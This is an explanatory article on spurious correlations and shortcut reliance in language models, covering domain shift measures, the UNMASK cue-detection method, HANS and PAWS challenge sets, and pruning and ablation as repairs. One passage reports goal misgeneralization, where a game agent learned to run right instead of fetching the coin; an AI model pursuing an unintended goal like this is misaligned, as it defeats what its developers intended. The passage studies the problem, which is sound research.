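# Spurious correlations in language models, and whether pruning can repair failure across domains

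## What spurious correlations, domains and pruning are

A language model learns from text which features go with which answers. Researchers call a link between a feature and an answer a spurious correlation when it holds only because of where the text came from, not because of what the words mean. Suppose a model is trained to sort restaurant reviews into positive and negative, and most of the reviewers love pizza and dislike sushi. The model can score well on those reviews by checking which dish they mention, but it will make mistakes on reviews from a city where people like the sushi. One proposed repair is pruning, in which engineers look for the parts of the trained network that carry the link and permanently remove them. Whether anything useful remains depends on what else the network has learned.

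### Domains and cues

A domain is a body of text, such as restaurant reviews or hospital notes, with its own subject, source or style, and so its own statistics. Developers train or tune a model on the source domain, and people then use it on a different one, the target domain. For example, a spam filter built from one person's mail might be used on someone else's inbox.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) calls a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. The cue is the feature on which the correlation rests. In text, it can be a word, a sentence pattern, or the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice list. In images, it can be the background. The paper describes a thought experiment in which most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A network trained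 on these photographs learns to tell pasture from desert, and then fails on a cow standing on a beach.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) contrasts "pizza" with "amazing" in the sentence "the pizza was amazing". Both words may correlate with positive reviews, but it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza and hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the label unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" flips it. So a spurious cue's correlation with the label tends to vary across domains, and editing the cue tends not to change the right answer. Eisenstein argues that a cue with one of these properties usually has the other, because how often two things occur together changes more readily between bodies of text than what words mean.

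Let Y be the label, S the content that determines it, and C the cue. The correlation between C and Y is spurious when the probability of the label given the content, P(Y | S), is the same in every domain, but the probability of the label given the cue, P(Y | C), changes from one domain to another. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) states a closely related condition for a simplified, linear model of data.

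In Eisenstein's toy model, a single quantity α, between −1 and 1, sets the correlation between dish and verdict without changing what the adjectives mean. Pizza with praise and sushi with complaint each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the two opposite pairings each have probability (1 − α)/4. The chance of praise given pizza is therefore (1 + α)/2, which is 90% when α is 0.8, 50% when α is 0, and 10% when α is −0.8.

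Statistics alone cannot identify which cues are spurious. In 2021 Gardner and colleagues proposed that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, since context (a "not", for instance) can reverse the effect of any word. Eisenstein's analysis shows how broad this definition is. In the toy grammar, every word is uninformative only if dish and verdict are independent and negation is exactly balanced. Real text will almost never meet these conditions, so "delicious" counts as suspect along with "pizza". Someone who knows the task has to decide which correlations are accidental. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model for part of that decision. The model proposes surface patterns that recur in the data but are not logically necessary for the task, and the method then tests these patterns by editing the inputs.

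A spurious correlation is a property of data, and a model can train on text full of such cues without relying on them. Shortcut reliance means that the model's answer changes when the cue changes, even though the right answer stays the same. Finding a spurious correlation in the training data is therefore only a reason to test the model for shortcut reliance. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that large language models rely on links between sentence pattern and subject area.

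### A repair that lowers the score

In the review example, when α is 0.8, the dish agrees with the label in 90% of source-domain cases. Suppose a rule based on content, meaning what the reviewer wrote about the food, is right 85% of the time in every domain. Its errors come from sarcasm and mixed verdicts.

Ordinary training adjusts a network to make as few errors as possible on the training data, and here that leads to the cue. One might hope the network would combine the two signals. If their errors are independent, though, they disagree in 22% of cases, and the dish is right in 13.5% and the content in 8.5%. The best policy is then to go with the dish every time, and the content rule adds nothing. (Real networks work with graded evidence and would probably end up with some mixture, so actual cases are less stark.)

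| Domain | Accuracy of the cue-follower | Accuracy of the content rule |
|---|---|---|
| Source: cue agrees with the label in 90% of cases | 90% | 85% |
| Target: cue is uninformative | 50% | 85% |
| Target: cue is reversed | 10% | 85% |

Replacing the cue with the content rule lowers the score by five points on an in-domain test, which uses unseen examples from the source domain. It raises the score by 35 or 75 points on a cross-domain test, which uses a domain that played no part in training, tuning, pruning or selecting the model. A team that accepts only repairs that leave the in-domain score intact will therefore reject the true repair. But in a target domain where the cue still agrees with the label 87% of the time, the model that follows the cue still scores higher than the repaired one.

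The 90% average also combines very different results on two kinds of example. Nine in ten source-domain examples are cue-aligned (following the cue gives the right answer) and one in ten is cue-conflicting. The cue-follower gets all of the aligned examples right and all of the conflicting ones wrong, while the content rule gets 85% of each right if its errors are unrelated to the cue. Testers use this difference when they build challenge sets, in which a suspected cue points to the wrong answer.

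Arjovsky and colleagues measured a similar effect by training networks to tell low handwritten digits from high ones. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that no rule based on shape could exceed 75% accuracy. They then coloured the digits so that colour agreed with the label in 80% of cases in one training set, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test set. An ordinary network reached 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set, while a network trained on grey digits reached 73.5% and 73.0%. Removing colour therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 points on the training sets and raised it by about 56 on the test set. Their own training method, which looks for a single rule that is optimal in both training sets, reached 70.8% and 66.9% without their specifying which feature to ignore.

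That result came from a small network and an artificial cue, but *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found a similar trade-off in larger systems. It tested 15 models that answer questions about pictures. Fine-tuning (further training) on synthetic examples helped with spurious patterns that the models had not encountered before, but lowered overall performance.

### Rules that agree throughout training

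A repair does not always lower the in-domain score. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish the situation above, where the cue beats the content in-domain, from one where several rules tie. They trained models repeatedly, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed (the number that fixes the random starting point), and got models with equivalent in-domain scores that behaved very differently under stress tests. When rules tie, a model can use a better rule without lowering its in-domain score, but that score can't show which rule is better. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, where a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Shape and the number of white pixels both solve the task. Location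 does too, because the stars always appeared in the same two corners, and location is the rule the network learned.

Ties of this sort are why the subject matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. If two rules agree on all the training data, there are no cue-conflicting examples to reveal the wrong one, no in-domain test can tell them apart, and they may disagree only after deployment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues rewarded an agent for fetching a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent dodged obstacles as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward had been correct throughout training. *Goal Misgeneralization*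 (2022) makes the general point that a correct specification does not guarantee the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues think this may be more dangerous than incompetence, since a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more harm. They also found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels helped a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin to explain how misalignment can arise, though a small game-playing agent is quite different from a language model and the comparison is partly an analogy.

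### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Researchers call these lists, which each layer updates, the residual stream. Each part of a layer takes numbers from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. Because the parts only add to the stream, an engineer can remove one and the rest will still run, though perhaps badly.

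A layer contains two sorts of part. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, for example from a name to a later pronoun. A feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, write the block as

MLP(x) = σ(W₁x + b₁)W₂ + b₂

where x is the list of numbers at one position, W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned constants, and σ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of σ(W₁x + b₁) is a neuron. The first table determines how strongly the neuron responds to a given input, and the second determines what its response adds to the stream. Removing a neuron means fixing its entry at zero. Removing a whole layer means letting the stream pass by unchanged.

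These parts differ greatly in number. BERT, Google's 2018 language model, has 144 attention heads in its basic version. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which removing these heads one at a time showed that most contributed little. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) counted between 234 and 1,188 heads and feed-forward blocks in models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, compared with 229,376 to 350,208 neurons. They found that the heads and blocks that matter for one task are largely the ones that matter for others, so switching off one task's set hurt an unrelated task about as much. Neurons were far more specific to a task, but few of the same neurons recurred from one example of the task to the next. Both findings make it harder to remove one cue and leave everything else intact.

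### Ablation

Researchers use ablation to learn what part of a model does. They switch the part off and observe how the model's answers change. Unlike pruning, ablation is only an experiment. Zero ablation replaces the part's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the part's average output over a set of texts, which keeps its usual contribution and removes only what varied with the input.

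The choice matters because if a head's output normally hovers around some value, later layers have adapted to it, and a zero can disrupt them even when the head held nothing useful. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) separate two effects of ablation, the loss of information about the input and the disruption that the replacement value causes in later layers. To isolate the loss of information, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. They tested GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median head or block, the least harmful constant did 11.1% of the damage of zero ablation and 33.0% of the damage of mean ablation. Most of the damage measured by either standard method on that task therefore came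 from the replacement value rather than from lost information.

Mean ablation disturbs the model less than zero ablation does. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that with zero ablation it had to keep more parts to preserve performance. But in preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), the workable versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. Neither method should be treated as a direct measure of importance. The same caution applies to pruning, which usually amounts to permanent zero ablation, so some of the change in a pruned model's answers may come from the disturbance itself.

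### Pruning for size and pruning for behaviour

A subnetwork is the part of a network that remains after pruning. Most engineers prune to get a smaller or faster model that does the same job. They try to remove the parts that contribute least, and they succeed if the subnetwork's answers hardly change.

Pruning to change a model's behaviour, unlike pruning to shrink it, removes parts that contribute a lot to the wrong kind of answer, and success means that some answers change. Any reduction in size is incidental. Engineers choose the parts using an adaptation set, which can be very small. Ali and colleagues, for example, prune neurons that strongly influence confident answers, and their experiments use an adaptation set of ten examples.

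In the restaurant example, pruning for size and pruning for behaviour can remove different rules. Someone pruning for size, with only the source domain to check against, could delete the whole content rule without lowering the score, because the dish alone is enough to reach the full 90%. To improve behaviour, they should want to remove the dish cue and have the score fall to 85%. That result is possible only if the network learned the content rule in the first place, because pruning only takes things away. If the network had learned only the dish cue, removing it would leave the model guessing.

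## Telling reliance on a shortcut from other causes of failure in a new domain

Pruning can help in a new domain only if the model fails there because of something it learned and would do better without. A low score in the new domain doesn't show that this is the cause. Suppose a classifier trained on restaurant reviews from one city scores 90% on unseen reviews from that city and 70% on reviews from another. It may have relied on mentions of particular dishes that don't predict the label in the second city. But the 20-point drop could also have several other causes, none of which is a reason to prune.

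### What each cause looks like

When a model relies on a cue that no longer holds, such as a link between sushi and negative reviews, its errors concentrate on examples that conflict with the cue, such as positive reviews of sushi. Accuracy on examples that fit the cue stays roughly the same, and swapping the dish in a review tends to change the model's prediction.

The model may instead lack knowledge or vocabulary. For example, reviewers in the target city may use slang that was absent from its training data. The errors then occur in reviews with unfamiliar words, whichever dish they discuss, and rewriting a review in plainer language restores the right answer. Measuring how different the new text is overall won't show whether vocabulary is the cause. Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* that existing measures of drift have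 generally not considered the specific dimensions of language that affect performance.

A model can also fail because labelling conventions differ between domains. If annotators in the source city labelled three-star reviews positive and those in the target city labelled them negative, the model is marked wrong for applying the rule it learned. The errors are concentrated in borderline reviews and are mostly positive predictions for reviews labelled negative. A person following the source city's instructions would make the same errors. In the notation used earlier, P(Y | S) has changed as well as P(Y | C).

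Or the target task may be harder, because its reviews contain more sarcasm and more mixed verdicts. In that case, human readers and a model trained on the target city's own reviews will probably struggle too.

An unfamiliar prompt format matters mainly for general-purpose models that receive the task as written instructions. Perhaps the source test asked for "positive" or "negative" and the target test asks for "A" or "B". Rewording the prompt then moves the score although the reviews are the same, and some of the "wrong" answers turn out to be right answers in a form that the scoring program rejected. (A format can also contain a cue. A model that favours option A whatever A contains is relying on answer position.)

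Removing the dish cue helps only where the dish cue causes the errors. It doesn't teach the model slang or the target city's rule for three-star reviews, or help it recognize sarcasm. It could make these problems worse if the model also used the deleted neurons for other parts of the task. Several causes are likely to be present at once, so the team needs to estimate how much each contributes.

### Source drop and target drop

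The usual way to report a failure across domains is the source drop, which compares the model with itself on its home ground. The target drop compares it with a model trained on the target domain. Write A(S→T) for the score of a model trained on the source and tested on the target, and so on for the other combinations:

source drop = A(S→S) − A(S→T)

target drop = A(T→T) − A(S→T)

Suppose a model scores 90% on reviews from the city it was trained on and 70% on reviews from a target city, while a model trained on the target city's reviews scores 82% there. The source drop is 90 − 70 = 20 points, and the target drop is 82 − 70 = 12. Poor transfer doesn't explain the other 8 points, which are the difference between the two models' in-domain scores.

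*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of the two measures. Calderon and colleagues thought earlier research had used disparate set-ups and too few kinds of task. They examined more than 14,000 domain shifts across 21 fine-tuned models and few-shot language models, which learn a task from a handful of examples in the prompt. Both types lost accuracy when the domain changed. The fine-tuned models were more accurate in-domain, but the few-shot models were often more accurate in new domains. The study also found that a large source drop often came from moving to a harder domain rather than from a failure of robustness, and it recommends reporting the target drop as well.

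An easy target domain can instead hide a transfer failure. A model that scores 90% on its source domain and 88% on its target looks robust, but if a model trained on the target domain reaches 97% there, the target drop is 9 points.

Neither measure identifies a cue. Slang or a new labelling rule could produce the 12-point target drop just as well as a misleading dish could. The target-trained model may also use cues of its own. If diners in the target city love sushi, that model can get part of its 82% by checking for sushi, and the target drop then includes points that come from a shortcut and aren't worth recovering. Cues may also account for some of the 8 points attributed to difficulty. If part of the 90% in the source city came from the dish cue, no model can get those points where the dish carries no information, so the target domain looks harder than it is. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst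 Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2024) likewise concludes that not all out-of-domain tests provide insight into robustness.

### How much of the drop a changed cue could explain

To get closer to the cue, the team can split the source test by whether the dish points to the right answer. Say 90% of the source examples are cue-aligned and the model gets 94% of them right, while 10% are cue-conflicting and it gets 54% of those right. The total comes to the 90% already reported:

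0.9 × 94 + 0.1 × 54 = 90

In the target city the dish is uninformative, so half of the examples are cue-aligned and half are cue-conflicting. If the model does as well on each group as it did before, its score should be

0.5 × 94 + 0.5 × 54 = 74

The changed mix therefore accounts for 16 of the 20 points lost. The actual score was 70, so the other 4 points come from something else. The 16 points equal the fall in the cue-aligned share (0.4) times the gap between the groups (40 points), so a changed mix does not lower the score if the model handles both groups equally well.

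*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the general form of this calculation. Let Z₀(x) be the model's average loss on inputs of type x in the source domain and Z₁(x) its average loss on them in the target domain, and let E₀ and E₁ be averages over the source and target inputs. The change in average loss is then

(E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

The part in brackets is the effect of a different mix of inputs, and the rest is the effect of doing better or worse on the same inputs. If each error counts as a loss of 1, the average loss is the error rate, which in the source city is 6% on aligned examples and 46% on conflicting ones. An even mix raises the average error from 10% to 26%, which accounts for the 16 points. The rise from 26% to the observed 30% accounts for the other 4. In the paper's version, x is the complete input, so the leftover term reflects a change in how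 labels depend on inputs. Here x is only the example's group, so the leftover 4 points also include the effect of any slang or sarcasm that makes the examples within a group harder.

All this assumes that the accuracy of each group carries over from source to target, which the team can check if it has labelled target examples. A score of 70% could come from 90% on aligned examples and 50% on conflicting ones, a loss of four points on each, which suggests a general difficulty such as vocabulary. It could also come from 94% and 46%, with the whole loss on the conflicting examples. In that case, either the cue caused more of the failure than the 74% prediction implied, or the target city's conflicting reviews are harder in some other way.

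Sometimes the source data can't support the comparison. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) points out that one can compare how labels depend on inputs only for inputs that occur in both domains. Its method builds a shared distribution from this overlap and splits the drop in performance into three terms: the shift from source inputs to shared inputs, the change in how labels depend on the shared inputs, and the shift from shared inputs to target inputs. If the target city's reviews are mostly about dishes not served in the source city, there is little overlap, and the source accuracies provide almost no information about those reviews.

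The 16-point gap also doesn't measure how much pruning would recover, because losing the cue lowers accuracy on the aligned examples. If the repaired model gets 80% of each group right, its predicted target score rises 6 points, from 74% to 80%, while its source score falls from 90% to 80%. It would recover all 16 points only by getting 90% of both groups right. If it got 74% of both, accuracy would stay the same in the target city and fall 16 points in the source city.

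### From a correlation to a cue in use

The 40-point gap between the groups is only circumstantial evidence of shortcut reliance. Someone who praises sushi in a city that dislikes it may hedge or joke, so even a model that ignored the dish might misclassify those reviews. To establish shortcut reliance, a tester has to edit the cue itself.

*UNMASK* automates both the search for cues and this test. Its main experiments use two small classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa (a 2019 model of similar design), trained on natural language inference. In this task the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise supports the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Earlier researchers had found that such models rely on shared words and on negation, so the method could be checked against known cues.

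The search starts with 5,000 examples with their labels removed. GPT-4o reads them in batches of 40 and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a short computer expression that is true or false for any example, such as "the hypothesis contains one of these negation words". A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the expressions match their descriptions. Removing faulty expressions and duplicates leaves 172 of the 625 candidates.

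A program then filters the patterns statistically. It runs every expression on every example and computes an odds ratio, the odds of a given label where the pattern is present divided by the odds where it is absent. A pattern passes if the ratio is at least 1.5, if chance is an unlikely explanation even after correction for the number of patterns tried, and if the result holds on data set aside for this check. For example, negation words in the hypothesis have an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction. About 53% of the pairs that contain one are contradictions, compared with a third of all pairs in the sample. Of the patterns that pass, the method keeps the ten with the highest scores.

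*UNMASK* first uses the trained classifier in a quick screening test on cue-conflicting examples. The test checks whether the classifier predicts "contradiction" more often when a negation word is present, even though that answer is wrong. All ten patterns passed for both classifiers. But this is the same sort of evidence as the gap between the two groups of reviews, and another property of those examples could explain the result.

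The decisive step is to edit the text. GPT-4o rewrites an example so that the pattern disappears and the relation between the sentences stays the same. The program confirms that the expression is now false, and Qwen3-32B judges the relation afresh without seeing the intended label. If an edit fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again. For each accepted pair, the method computes

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

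where p is the classifier's probability for the label that goes with the pattern. The pattern counts as used if the average Δp is below −3 percentage points and a paired significance test gives a p-value under 0.01. These edits start from examples that carry the associated label, so they measure how much the cue props up answers that were right. The evidence that it also produces wrong ones comes from the screening.

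In one published edit, about temples in Nepal, the premise is that both Hindu and Buddhist temples can take the pagoda form. The original hypothesis contradicts this with "neither" and "no one", and the edited one does so with "cannot" and "unknown". The program counts the negation pattern as removed because its word list contains "can't" but not "cannot". A classifier that relied on negation in general could still use the negation in the edited text, so an edit like this can understate its reliance.

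### What the edits showed

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Five of them illustrate the range:

| Pattern | Label it goes with | Odds ratio | Average change for BERT after the edit | Used by BERT | Used by RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 points | Yes | Yes |
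| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 points | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 points | No | No |

The result in the last row is better read as inconclusive. *UNMASK* presents it as the best illustration that a correlation in the data doesn't prove that a classifier uses it, since the pattern has the highest odds ratio of the ten and neither classifier passed the test for it. But only 27 edited pairs were available, and the paper estimates that a test of that size had a 34% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one observed. BERT's average change was −7.4 points, nearly the same as the −7.9 for negation words, which passed with 421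 pairs.

The row above it is more convincing evidence. BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the same data and tested on the same 78 edited pairs. The probability BERT assigned to contradiction fell by an average of 6.8 points, while RoBERTa's hardly changed (a t-statistic of −0.11, where a value near zero means no detectable effect). Both models could have learned the correlation, but only BERT came to depend on it. The test also did not show RoBERTa relying on two other patterns that BERT uses, though the evidence that it ignores them is less clear.

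Faulty edits could inflate the measured effects. If an edit accidentally changes the right answer, a good classifier should change its prediction, and the method will record that as reliance on a cue. A graduate-level reviewer checked 50 of the accepted inference edits and found that 45 strictly preserved the label. If each of the other five took a flawless classifier's confidence in the original label from near certainty to near zero, the average drop would be ten points, about as large as the measured effects. However, the reviewer considered all five borderline, and some of the edits had little effect on RoBERTa, which suggests that bad edits don't explain all of the measured effects.

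When several patterns occur in one example, GPT-4o removes them together (four at once in the Nepal example), so Δp gives only an upper bound on what each pattern contributes. Δp also measures a change in probability, so an average fall of eight points may change few answers.

### Use does not make a cue spurious

Editing a text can show that a model uses a feature, but not whether it should. In a test on toxic online comments, *UNMASK* found that both classifiers used all ten patterns it had selected. Removing words for sexual orientation, along with any other selected patterns in the comment, lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 49.4 points. This dependence is alarming because mentioning a group of people doesn't make a comment toxic. But the largest effect, 66.8 points, came from words such as "idiot" and "stupid", and insults are a large part of what toxicity means. The ten patterns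 therefore include both shortcuts, like the pizza in the earlier example, and relevant features, like "amazing".

Film reviews gave the opposite result. The statistical filter selected words such as "excellent" and "terrible", with average odds ratios of about 5, and BERT failed the test for all 13 patterns that had enough examples. The average change was under one point. This shows that BERT's predictions don't depend on any of these word lists. It doesn't show that BERT makes no use of the words, because the edits had to preserve the review's verdict, and a long review that loses the word "excellent" usually contains plenty of other praise. The experiment also used only one training run of one model.

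A model may still rely on shortcuts even if this method finds none, because the method can find only patterns that a short expression can detect. *UNMASK* lists topic and style among the things the method misses, so it could well overlook a link between sentence pattern and subject area. Its causal tests also covered only classifiers of BERT's size.

Confirming that a model uses a cue doesn't show how to remove it. *UNMASK* compared several repairs on HANS, a challenge set in which many examples with high word overlap are not entailments. The unrepaired BERT got over 97% of the entailments right but only 9.5% of the non-entailments in the plainest overlap category, and it scored 52.4% overall. The best repair retrained BERT alongside a simple model that saw only the confirmed patterns, so that learning those patterns did less to reduce the training loss. This raised the HANS score to 65.0%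 and lowered the in-domain score by at most 1.2 points. Retraining only BERT's final layer cut the average effect of the edits (Δp) by 62%, but it lowered the in-domain score by 3.4 points with no compensating gain in robustness, so a smaller Δp is not enough to show that a repair worked.

The repair closest to pruning was LEACE, which erases the directions in a model's activations that carry a chosen feature. It raised BERT's accuracy on the same category of non-entailments from 9.5% to 50.2%, but accuracy on the entailments fell to 72.2% and the in-domain score fell by about 15 points. On film reviews, where the edits had shown no reliance on a shortcut, erasing the directions for the selected sentiment words lowered BERT's accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2%.

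## Choosing tests that separate in-domain generalisation from transfer

In *UNMASK*, a BERT classifier scored 84.6% on an ordinary test of natural language inference but only 9.5% on one category of HANS. A team that ran only the ordinary test would have missed this failure.

Researchers usually test a model on a random held-out split, which means they shuffle their examples, train on most of them and test on the rest. This reveals when a model has only memorized its training examples, but not when it relies on a spurious cue, because shuffling leaves the cue as reliable in the test examples as in the training ones. Collecting more test examples from the same source makes the measurement more precise but doesn't solve this problem.

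### Guessing the answer from half the question

This problem appeared in natural language inference because of how researchers collected the data. For two large datasets, SNLI (2015) and MultiNLI (MNLI, 2018), crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone. Although the correct label depends on the premise, which the classifier never saw, it got 67.0% right on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label.

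The workers often contradicted a premise by using "nobody" or "never", or by mentioning a cat where the photo showed a dog. When they had to write something true, they used vaguer words, such as "animal" for a dog or "outdoors" for a beach. Researchers call the traces of these habits annotation artefacts. Such artefacts are common. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study in which hypothesis-only models did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets.

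A hypothesis-only score shows that the data contain a cue, but not that a model with access to both sentences uses it. Gururangan's team therefore called a test example Easy if the hypothesis-only classifier got it right and Hard if it didn't. DIIN, a strong network from before BERT, scored 86.5% on all of SNLI, 93.4% on the Easy examples and 72.7% on the Hard ones. The gap suggests that DIIN uses the cue, though Hard examples may also be harder for other reasons.

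### HANS and PAWS

A hypothesis-only classifier can't detect a cue that lies in the relation between the premise and the hypothesis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were assuming entailment in three situations: when the hypothesis reuses only words from the premise, when it copies an unbroken stretch of the premise, and when it copies a complete grammatical unit. In the MNLI training data, they found 2,158 examples where the word-reuse rule gives the right answer and 261 where it gives the wrong one. Those 261 were weak evidence against the rule because in 133 of them the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, so a model could learn an exception for negation and otherwise keep the rule.

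HANS contains 1,000 examples from each of 30 sentence templates, half of them cue-aligned and half cue-conflicting. In one cue-conflicting example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", although every word in the second sentence appears in the first. Four models trained on MNLI, including a BERT that scored 84.1% on the MNLI test, got nearly all the cue-aligned examples right. They mostly scored under 10% on the cue-conflicting ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

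Some of the sentences are difficult, and crowd workers averaged only 76% on a sample, compared with 97% for trained linguists. But difficulty alone doesn't explain the models' errors, which were nearly all wrong predictions of entailment. The crowd workers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%). To allow this comparison, a challenge set must include the half of the examples where the cue points to the right answer. Without that half, a model that always answered "not entailed" would get full marks.

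*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) applies the same idea to paraphrases. Models often learned to recognize paraphrases from pairs of Quora questions, where pairs made of the same words usually mean the same thing. To create the PAWS pairs, a program swapped words, turning "flights from New York to Florida" into "flights from Florida to New York", and people labeled the results. BERT scored 90.5% on ordinary Quora pairs and 33.5% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "paraphrase" would have scored almost as well.

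A challenge set covers only the cues its designers thought of, and it becomes much less useful once similar examples enter the training data. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to BERT's training raised its PAWS score to 85.0% and left its Quora score at 90.5%. That could be a real repair, or BERT could have just learned to recognise PAWS pairs. McCoy and colleagues found evidence of this second kind of learning on HANS. BERT did very well after training on examples from all 30 templates, but when they withheld some templates, it scored 0% on passive sentences where entailment was the right answer. BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, because the remaining templates included passive sentences where entailment was wrong.

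### A hundred runs of one recipe

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the final classifier's random starting weights and the order of the training examples. In-domain accuracy was always between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS examples where word reuse points to the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. In the simplest category, which swaps subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%.

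Picking the run with the best in-domain score is unlikely to help. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned BERT 1,000 times on a paraphrase task and found that the top 15% of runs on the validation data beat the average by only 0.09% on the test data. The differences between runs on HANS seem more fundamental. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that a later analysis found the runs that generalized and the runs that relied on word reuse in separate basins, which are regions of good solutions with worse solutions between them.

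This makes single comparisons risky. The standard deviation between runs was 12 points for the conflicting word-reuse examples, so the difference between two randomly chosen runs has a standard deviation of about 17 points (12 × √2). A newly trained model could beat an old one by 15 points even if the training recipe were no better. With ten runs of each recipe, the standard deviation of the difference in averages falls to about 5 points. Comparing a trained model before and after pruning avoids some of this noise because both scores come from the same run, but the result may hold only for that run. Pruning also involves random choices. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) pruned one BERT in several ways. The pruned versions scored within about 3 points of each other in-domain but ranged from 4.1% to 50.2% on one HANS category.

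Recent work has the same problem. In one comparison in *UNMASK* (August 2026), BERT models trained to avoid the cues it found averaged 54.3% on the conflicting word-reuse examples, with a spread of ±18.9 points over three runs. Simpler ways of finding cues led to about 40%, but each was run only once, so the advantage is uncertain.

The evidence for larger models is less direct. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters, did best on figurative-language inference datasets whose premises and hypotheses overlap most. The model may be relying on word overlap, but the datasets also differ in sentence length and other ways, and a correlation across datasets can't show which of these differences explains the results. BERT's HANS scores are therefore a poor guide to how a 2026 frontier model would do.

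### Accuracy by cue group

If the suspected cue is easy to recognize, a team can sort its existing test examples by cue and label, which takes less work than writing a challenge set. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divided MNLI into six groups, one for each combination of the three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word. BERT's accuracy averaged 82.5% on the test data but was only 65.7% in its worst group. Its training accuracy was at least 99.9% in every group, so the gap appeared only on unseen examples.

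Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the group accuracies. It also gives a guarantee of sorts. If a_g is the accuracy in group g and q_g is that group's share of a target domain, the target accuracy is

Σ q_g a_g ≥ min a_g

So overall accuracy can't fall below the worst group's, however the mix of groups changes. This holds only if accuracy within each group stays the same.

The groups also depend on how the cue is defined. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports that 76.1% of MNLI examples with a negation word are contradictions, while the sample in *UNMASK* gave about 53%, probably in part because *UNMASK* used a broader word list. If nobody suspects a cue, the test will have no groups for it, and the worst-group score can look fine while the model relies on that cue.

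Small test groups can also make the lowest group score misleadingly low. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of six groups, and each group has 50 test examples, the lowest of the six measured scores will average about 73% by chance. Entailments with a negation word made up 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples in the version of MNLI that Sagawa and colleagues used, so a small random test sample would contain very few of them.

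### Changing the cue or changing the answer

Group scores compare different texts, while minimal edits compare a text with a slightly altered copy of itself. Some edits, like those in *UNMASK*, change the cue and keep the answer, so the model's prediction should stay the same. Others keep the cue and change the answer, for example by replacing "amazing" with "greasy" in a pizza review, so the prediction should change.

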